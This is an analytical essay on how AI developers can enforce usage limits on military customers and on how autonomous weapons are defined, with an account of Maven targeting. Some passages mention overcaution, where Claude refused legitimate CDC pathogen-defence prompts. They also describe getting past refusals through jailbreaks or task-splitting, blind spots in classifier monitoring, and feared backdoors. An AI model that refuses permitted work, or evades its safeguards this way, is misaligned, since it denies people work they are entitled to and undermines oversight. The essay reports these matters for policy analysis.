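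Suppose an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile Americans from a purchased file of phone locations. The ban would not have changed what the analyst saw on screen, and Anthropic would have received no alert. The company could have found out only if an official, a contractor or a journalist told it, and anyone who disclosed a secret programme to someone without clearance would have risked prosecution. With proof of a breach, Anthropic could have ended its agreements or gone to court, but it could not have accessed the copy of the model the analyst was using.

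Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls such limits "brittle in practice". That seems right for deliberate, secret violations. But military organisations employ lawyers who read contracts, and an officer who asks whether a use is allowed will get an answer. The Pentagon evidently thought the two bans constrained it, since it spent months trying to remove them. A contract term relies on the customer's own habits of compliance, so it should work best for uses that many people have to approve.

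The bans also served as a manufacturer's warning. Anthropic said in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Such a warning can benefit even a customer who ignores it. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy and has never tried to use the policy to control what customers do.

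### Refusals trained into the model

Training builds a restriction into the model, so the restriction applies wherever the model runs. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) outlines Anthropic's method. The company's staff write a "constitution", a long document about the character and values Claude should have. Among other things, Anthropic uses it to generate artificial training examples, and training on them makes answers in the spirit of the document more likely. Anthropic has not published the technical details of the current process.

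In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on the aim of this training, which he said makes Claude follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Anthropic has also blocked Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

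A model trained to refuse a request can block it on an air-gapped network, even though the company doesn't see the refusal. Training is the only one of the five methods that needs nothing from the company after the handover.

It is also imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. This probably happened because questions from people who fight dangerous pathogens can look a lot like questions from people who want to spread them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. The D.C. Circuit, however, counted such episodes among the reasons the Pentagon could doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

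Models also fail to refuse some requests they should. If someone asks a model to find the vehicles in drone footage that match a description, it usually can't know whether an analyst will read the list or a program will pass it to a weapon. Users can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless, or use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. In a June 2026 notice reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could yet resist jailbreaks perfectly.

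Anthropic had also loosened the training for Claude Gov, so an officer couldn't conclude that the usage policy allowed a request just because the model had answered it.

Anthropic can replace a deployed Claude model but cannot patch it, which limits both the company and the Pentagon. If Anthropic learned that someone was misusing Claude Gov, it could not make the deployed copy stricter. If the model kept refusing a request from soldiers for no good reason, the Pentagon would have to wait for a new model and repeat the testing. Testing can be slow even for unclassified networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT received approval for unclassified work on 31 August after months of security testing.

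Emil Michael's March memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors. Anthropic responded with evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

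The remaining, narrower worry is that a supplier could train unwanted behaviour into the next version before handing it over, and that testers might miss it. The district judge accepted that many defence software vendors could hide something in an update without the Pentagon noticing, and so did not treat the danger as particular to Anthropic.

### Classifiers and who reads them

A classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to involve something forbidden. The operator decides whether a high score blocks the exchange, alerts someone or is only logged. Anthropic can detect harmful activity on its commercial service as it happens and sometimes intervene.

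Claude Gov had a much weaker version. Its monitor recorded risk scores for prompts but could not intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic could read neither the scores nor the prompts, so the scores could help only someone on the government's side of the network who chose to look at them.

Even a classifier that reports to the company will miss a lot if it judges one request at a time. In the location-data example, matching addresses to names looks like ordinary record-keeping, and the surveillance only becomes visible across many requests. Companies keep records to deal with this. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in 2026, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and it admitted that this was a disadvantage with customers. An intelligence agency is unlikely to let a supplier store a month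 of classified prompts outside the agency's systems.

### Where the model runs

A company that hosts a model on computers it controls can enforce its limits much more simply, by cutting off access. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it disabled both models for every customer. Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of approved firms and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

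By contrast, after a presidential order in February to stop using Claude, the copies on classified networks kept running for months. The June episode also shows that a government can make a company use its off switch.

### Exceptions by telephone

The same distinction between permission and control matters for the meeting of 4 December 2025. By Michael's disputed account, Anthropic said at the meeting that officials would have to call it for exceptions to its bans. His memorandum described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

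Officials have told the story differently. Michael's version involves a Chinese hypersonic missile. The version a defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) involves an intercontinental ballistic missile, places the meeting about a month later, and has Amodei's reply begin "You could call us". These versions may merge several conversations.

Michael's objection doesn't depend on the exact wording. He told SecurityWeek that over three months he put scenarios to the company, first the missile and then a drone swarm, and that it offered an exception each time. He concluded that exceptions don't work because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. This is a serious point about contracts, because a list of exceptions covers only the cases somebody thought of, and officers facing an unforeseen one would have to ask the company or risk a breach.

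But on Claude Gov, a call could have changed only what the contract allowed, because Anthropic had no technical block to lift. If an officer had skipped the call, the model would have behaved the same way and the company would not have known. The delay that Michael feared would have come from the Pentagon's respect for the contract, which might still have slowed it in an emergency. A telephone exception would be much more dangerous with a hosted model whose classifiers block requests, because the officer could not proceed until someone at the company changed a setting.

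### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI designed its classified deal to keep more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says the deployment is cloud-only, so the models run in data centres and never on devices in the field. The company runs the technical safeguards around the model, called the safety stack, and keeps full discretion over them. This is supposed to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It also refuses to supply models without safety training. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

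OpenAI said that some of its rivals had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record largely supports this claim about Claude Gov, although the model kept some of its training. Amodei, however, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information and that the district court quotes.

The public evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. A classified cloud is a closed network, so whoever updates the classifiers has to work from inside it, with clearances and access that the government grants and can withdraw. OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether the classifiers block requests or only record them, and who reads the results. If OpenAI's staff read them and can block a request, the company has far more power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the logs stay with the Pentagon, the two arrangements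 have more in common than OpenAI suggests.

Company staff with security clearances could fill part of the gap. An engineer who helps a military unit connect a model to its software will learn what the software is for, which a classifier may never detect. But OpenAI describes the researchers' job as helping to improve the systems over time, so "in the loop" probably doesn't mean that a person reviews each request. They will see the projects the customer wants help with. If one of them notices a breach, secrecy rules limit whom they can tell, and they may not be able to tell some of the colleagues who would decide whether to end the contract.

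Anthropic's staff also had clearances, but clearances alone don't provide this kind of view. For a supplier without it, asking a partner is about the only way to find out how its model was used. When an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, Michael's memorandum listed the question among the reasons for treating the company as a risk.

### Whether a cloud-only model can control a weapon

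OpenAI says its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under the contract because this "would require edge deployment", in which the model runs on the weapon or another device in the field.

Such weapons are likely to carry their own software. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that depends on a distant data centre is then useless. Frontier models are also too large for the computers on small drones. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so sending a question to a remote model through one and receiving the answer takes around half a second, plus the time the model needs to run. A hypersonic missile covers roughly a kilometre and a half every second, so a model reached this way would be a poor choice for shooting one down.

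Most military targets are slower than that. For two decades American crews have flown armed drones over other continents from bases in the United States, sending their commands by satellite. The same delay would be tolerable if software replaced the pilot. A drone could film a depot and send the pictures to a data centre, where a model would pick out the vehicle that best fits a description. Ordinary software could then turn the answer into coordinates and send them back with an order to fire, so the drone would need no frontier model on board. If the vehicles stayed parked overnight, the model could choose the target the day before, and the drone would need no link at the moment of the strike.

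This arrangement would fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which depends on whether an operator has to intervene after activation and does not mention where the computer is. The absence of edge deployment therefore rules out weapons that need a frontier model on board and makes remote control by a model unreliable wherever the enemy can jam the link, but it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in general.

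OpenAI also cites the contract, existing law and its safety stack. Cloud hosting does help the safety stack, since every request has to pass through it. But the request in the depot example is to find the vehicles that match, which an analyst would also ask for. Whether a person reads the answer before something fires depends on the contractor's software, which the classifier doesn't see. The cleared engineers are more likely than the classifiers to notice that no one reads it first, provided that someone asks them to help build the connection.

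### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest case of a company enforcing its terms against a military customer involves ordinary cloud storage as well as AI. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in the Netherlands. Microsoft then commissioned a second review, led by an outside law firm.

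On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A provider can similarly detect unusually heavy use of its services without knowing what the customer is using them for.

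Records like these could not show whether the stored files were phone calls, whose calls they were, or whether Israeli officers had used them to choose targets. The public still depended on the journalists' documents and sources for those claims. Microsoft had also acknowledged in May that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers. The cut-off also came late. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

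Anthropic could not have carried out even this limited review of Claude Gov, because the equivalent records of how much computing each customer used, and for which services, would belong to the cloud provider and the contractors. Reporters would also have a harder time finding out what runs on an American classified network.

| Arrangement | Where the software ran | What the company could see | What the company could stop |
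|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Gov | Systems of its partners and the government | No prompts and no risk scores | Nothing once a model was in use, short of ending contracts |
| OpenAI, classified agreement | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety stack | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account | Possibly individual requests; may end the contract for a breach |
| Microsoft, Israeli unit | Microsoft's own data centres | Storage, spending and services used, but not content | Particular services |

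### Control and dependence

Anything that lets a company stop a forbidden use also lets it stop a permitted one. A classifier can block a legitimate request by mistake during an operation. A hosted model can become unavailable because hackers get into the supplier's systems, or after a letter from another government department. A military that plans around such a model depends on the supplier's judgment, competence and solvency. But a company that hands over a static copy it can't monitor has to trust the customer completely.

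Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI restated its three red lines and described its role as helping to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". In October it told California's governor that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls". A civilian regulator would see such a control as a safety feature, but a commander in the middle of an operation would see it as a weak point, at least if the supplier held it.

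The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which could not see or switch off its deployed models, and signed with OpenAI, which had more technical control because it kept its safety stack. The contract terms probably explain much of this choice. OpenAI had accepted limits defined by existing law, so its classifiers would in theory enforce only what the government had already agreed to. Officials seem to have worried more about a company claiming the right to decide how its models were used than about its technical control over them.

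Anthropic's lack of control did not save it in the Washington appeal either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that on this reasoning the government could treat any online service as a risk because its owner can cut off customers who don't pay. If the ruling stands, a supplier could still be excluded even if it has given up the means to enforce its limits.

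The government can reduce its dependence by buying from several suppliers, which is the lesson Michael drew from the months spent replacing Claude. One company's refusal then matters less, and the Pentagon can more easily let each supplier enforce its own limits. But those limits are also less effective, because a user can send a blocked request to another supplier's model.

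## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said in February 2026 that it had no intention of using AI for the weapons Anthropic wanted to ban. These positions are not compatible, because the three define autonomous weapons differently. A weapon can be autonomous under the Pentagon's rules without being "fully autonomous" in Anthropic's sense, and software that influences thousands of strikes may not count as a weapon under anyone's definition.

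### The Pentagon's three categories

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what a person still has to do after switching them on.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator" after someone has activated it. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a computer program cannot count as one.

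An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It chooses its targets and fires without needing a person to approve each attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may do almost everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering the missile.

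The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. An officer who fires missiles at the five tanks on a certain road is using semi-autonomous weapons. If the officer sends the same missiles to search a valley for any tank of the same model, they are autonomous weapons.

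The directive applies to non-lethal as well as lethal weapons. It doesn't apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it.

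The three officials who decide whether the Pentagon may develop an autonomous weapon are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the decision to field it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, holds the research post and so also helps decide whether the Pentagon may develop them.

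The reviewers must verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. They also check its legality, its risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the plans for realistic testing. Before the weapon is fielded, they look for test results, trained operators, clear procedures for switching it off, and a way to reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

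Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against objects;
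- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Horowitz added that the policy does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs the review, must allow its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which covers a Senate committee's proposal to spell out the standard in law, notes that it "has lacked a clear definition". Close allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight"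 and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The standard concerns how people design the weapon and train its operators. A commander can exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may act. Only the second way works for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. This flexibility makes sense for that gun, but it leaves unclear how much human involvement an offensive weapon needs. Reviewers decide that for each weapon, and the public rarely learns their decisions.

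The rest of the policy is more concrete. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and the responsible staff must be able to audit its data sources. Officials must also follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

Evidence on how well officials apply those principles is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not match them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early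 stage. The office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

### The ordered revision and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No new version had become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

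Trump's instructions could support either a looser or a stricter directive. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and that people can monitor and correct them. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego (2026) was worried that a revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked about targeting recommendations from software, which the directive barely covers.

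In April the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, a document that is unclassified but not public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them in current practice. The doctrine adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine passage is about the future and the official described the present.

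On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters to speed up the buying and use of drones and robots across the military. Two officials leading the preparations issued a timetable for setting it up on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Date | Planned step |
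|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the armed forces, including on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's legal powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nomination of the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability |

The dates may slip. The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support for the command in the annual defence bill.

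The command's name uses "autonomous" more loosely than the directive does. Its approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", and a drone with a remote pilot is unmanned but not autonomous. Testing is a greater difficulty. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that exercises and, when possible, combat will show which systems deserve rapid expansion. The directive requires rigorous testing before fielding, which it defines as putting a weapon into operational use rather than testing it. A weapon that attacks real enemies hardly seems to be only in testing, but officials in a hurry might argue that it is.

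### The companies' terms and the Red Cross definition

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work banned "lethal autonomous warfare", while its public statements refer to "fully autonomous weapons". Amodei's February statement described the latter as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. The phrases don't match exactly. "Lethal" excludes a drone that only jams radios, and "warfare" could cover an entire operation run by software as well as a single weapon. "Fully" leaves room to argue that a weapon is only partly autonomous if someone can stop it. These ambiguities support the official's complaint to Axios about unclear terms.

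OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a rule requires human control, a condition the company's public red line does not include. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires an appropriate level of human judgment but does not generally require human control. The contract clause would therefore apply only if reviewers had made human control a condition of approving a particular weapon, or if some other rule required it.

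The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses a working definition close to the Pentagon's. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes it as covering weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Their sensors detect features such as heat, shape or movement, and software compares these with a stored target profile. Landmines fit the definition, and the Red Cross has called them rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon excludes them from its directive.

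| Term | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system (Directive 3000.09) | Weapons that select and engage targets with no further step by an operator | Mines, cyber tools, software that is not part of a weapon system |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system (Directive 3000.09) | Autonomous weapons that an operator can stop in time | Weapons that nobody can recall after launch |
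| Semi-autonomous weapon system (Directive 3000.09) | Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected | Weapons sent after a general class of target |
| Autonomous weapon system (Red Cross) | Weapons that select targets and apply force without further human intervention, including defensive ones | Software that only navigates or analyses intelligence |
| "Fully autonomous weapons", "lethal autonomous warfare" (Anthropic) | Strikes with no human decision | Targets that a person approves; missile defence, by the company's account |
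| "Direct autonomous weapons systems" (OpenAI's red line) | Any such use of its models | Targets that a person approves |
| "Independently direct autonomous weapons" (OpenAI's contract) | Such use where a rule requires human control | Such use where no rule requires it |

### A ship's gun and a munition that hunts radars

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without anyone approving the shot. Under the directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because sailors can switch it off. It needs no senior review, because it defends a crewed ship and targets objects rather than people. It also meets the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which has no exception for defence.

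Taken literally, Anthropic's ban would also cover the Phalanx gun, but the company says every draft of its contract permitted missile defence. OpenAI's clause wouldn't apply, because no rule requires a human to control each shot. Neither restriction affects the gun in practice, since it runs on simpler software than the companies' models. The Phalanx is an accepted weapon, but it can still hit the wrong target. In 1991 one on the frigate USS Jarrett, apparently in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship USS Missouri.

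A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals. Its operators choose the area and the type of signal, but not the particular radar it attacks. Under the directive, the Harpy counts as autonomous because a type of target is not a "specific target group". An American version would need senior review because it attacks instead of defending. The Harpy fits the Red Cross definition almost perfectly, and it also fits Anthropic's phrase, at least if people are working at the radar. OpenAI's contract would again leave the matter to the Pentagon's rules.

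The same missile can fall into different categories depending on who fires it and how. The directive classifies a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an officer launches it at one known radar and plans the flight so that it will probably meet no other, even though the missile finds its target by itself. Just Security noted in July that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", although they could operate fully autonomously. Commanders need approval to use such weapons autonomously, but the hardware does not prevent them from doing so without it.

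An attack in Ukraine shows why outsiders find these cases hard to classify. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators steered the drone towards the station and software then picked out a specific target, probably propane tanks. Under the directive, the last step would count as ordinary guidance if the operators had already chosen the station as their target, but the drone was an autonomous weapon if they had chosen only the area. Investigators found the computer and the software in the wreckage, but they can't tell from it what the operators had decided.

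### Maven in the Iran war

Software that recommends targets for a person to approve does not meet any of the definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon would say that the person selects the target, so any weapon the person uses is at most semi-autonomous, and that the software itself may not be a weapon system. The Red Cross definition excludes software that only analyses intelligence. Anthropic permitted such work, and OpenAI's clause covers only a model acting independently. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the US military is known to have used a frontier model.

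The software is the Maven Smart System, which became a formal, budgeted Pentagon programme in March 2026. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite images, intelligence on enemy troops and the location of US forces. It can turn something a sensor spots into a proposed strike, compare the available aircraft and missiles, and present a commander with options.

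Press accounts of Claude's part in this vary. Newsmax mentions only that users could question Maven in ordinary language. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* states that Claude analysed intelligence, ranked targets by strategic importance and assessed the damage after strikes. The BBC's sources had also mentioned identifying potential targets. These accounts make it likely that a language model helped to rank targets, but this is not officially confirmed, and the Pentagon has not published its own description. According to Michael, other companies' models had taken over this work by the end of the summer.

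The scale of the bombing is better documented. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives more than 2,000 for the first six days. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that the US campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Adding that rate to the six-day total gives 9,000 to 14,000 by the end of the month, so the figures are roughly consistent, although some accounts count strikes and others count targets.

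The 1,000 targets on the first day work out at one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each one because many work at the same time and planners usually prepare target lists before a war starts. According to Republic World, Maven cut the time needed to prepare targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute. NDTV reports that the whole process from finding a target to hitting it fell from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Both claims could be true if the software does its part in under a minute and people take the rest of the time, but neither article gives the time for human review.

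NDTV describes a goal, set for an earlier exercise, of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. Republic World reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in an exercise did work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 soldiers had made all 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have had 72 seconds per decision. The two figures may come from different exercises, and nobody has shown that officers worked at this pace in Iran.

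The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the war, so the public doesn't know how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many proposals officers rejected, how long they looked at each one, or how often the software was wrong. The rejection rate would be especially useful. A rate of one in five would probably mean that officers were reading the proposals, while one in a thousand would mean that either the software was extraordinarily good or the review was superficial.

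US Central Command has said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". But O'Connor reports that former officials think the systems mostly worked as intended while the people using them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that these systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

The worst known mistake of the campaign was a strike on an elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an opinion about a type of system, not evidence that Maven or Claude chose the school.

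*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia to test supporters' claim that AI targeting makes strikes more precise. It found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase may have had other causes.

### Why an approval can be nominal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some student participants a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events it failed to announce and followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments in front of them showed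 it was wrong.

In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A person had formally made the decision to fire, but that decision depended on the computer's classification.

Several features of a system like Maven make the problem worse. The reviewer often sees the evidence the software collected and may have no time to look for anything else. If the software misses a report that a building is now a school, the reviewer won't see it either. Approving a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting one may require an explanation to a superior. After hundreds of correct suggestions, careful checking feels like a waste of time. A language model adds another difficulty because it can justify a bad ranking as fluently as a good one.

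Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with an independent source and enough time might catch 40 of the errors, leaving ten wrong strikes, while one who glances at each entry might catch five, leaving 45. The Pentagon could truthfully say in both cases that a human was in the loop, because a human approved every strike.

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. Republic World cites a 10% false positive rate for Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently.

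The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Training would help, as would more time, a second source of evidence, and a commander willing to be told no. The directive requires training and understandable, auditable systems only for weapon systems, so officials who class Maven as an intelligence tool don't have to apply those requirements to it.

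### A model that directs drones from a data centre

Suppose a frontier model in a data centre receives video from 20 armed drones, decides which vehicles to attack and sends each drone its target. The model selects every target, but only the drones carry explosives.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* warns that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as the hardware that flies and may overlook the software that makes the decision. CSIS analysts want the updated directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

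The current text probably already covers this case. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment needed to operate them, so the drones, the data link and the model can count as one system. That system selects and engages targets after activation. Treating the model as the operator would not make the system semi-autonomous, because an operator must be a person. An official could still argue that the model is separate planning software and therefore not part of a weapon system, but the CSIS wording would remove that argument.

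Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on the order a person gives the model. If a commander tells it to destroy the eight trucks parked at a certain depot, the commander has selected a specific target group, and the drones are semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any air-defence vehicle in the province, the commander has specified only a class of targets, so the system is autonomous and subject to senior review.

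In the province example, the Red Cross definition covers the drones and the model together, since no human intervenes between activation and attack. Anthropic's ban would apply on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's red line also covers this use, but its contract might still allow it, because the clause would not prohibit the use once the three senior officials had approved the system without requiring a person to control each strike.

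If the Pentagon instead had an officer approve each of the model's choices, the system would become semi-autonomous and satisfy every definition in the table, though the officer might have only a few seconds for each approval. American forces don't appear to have such a system yet, since CSIS describes Maven as a targeting tool that was not built to run thousands of drones at once. Commanders have a strong reason to want one, because a strike by a single small drone in Ukraine can require a crew of three to six. An army that wants to fly thousands of them needs software to do most of that work.

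## The moral arguments about autonomous weapons and the model's maker

Some people object to autonomous weapons because they think the weapons make too many mistakes, while others would object even if the weapons made none. The difference matters to Anthropic and its rivals, because a company that objects only to the mistakes will have no reason to refuse once engineers have fixed them.

### The argument from mistakes

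The laws of war require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Critics argue that software can't yet make these judgments reliably, so it shouldn't be allowed to choose whom to attack. The debatable part of this argument is the claim about software, which may be true in a city but false on the open sea, where a weapon that targets warships encounters few civilians.

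Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave the best-known reply in the late 2000s. He argued that robots should be compared with soldiers, who panic, shoot too early and sometimes take revenge for dead friends. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. Arkin thought engineers might build robots that did better than people in narrow situations, and that armies might then have a duty to use them. He didn't claim that such robots already existed.

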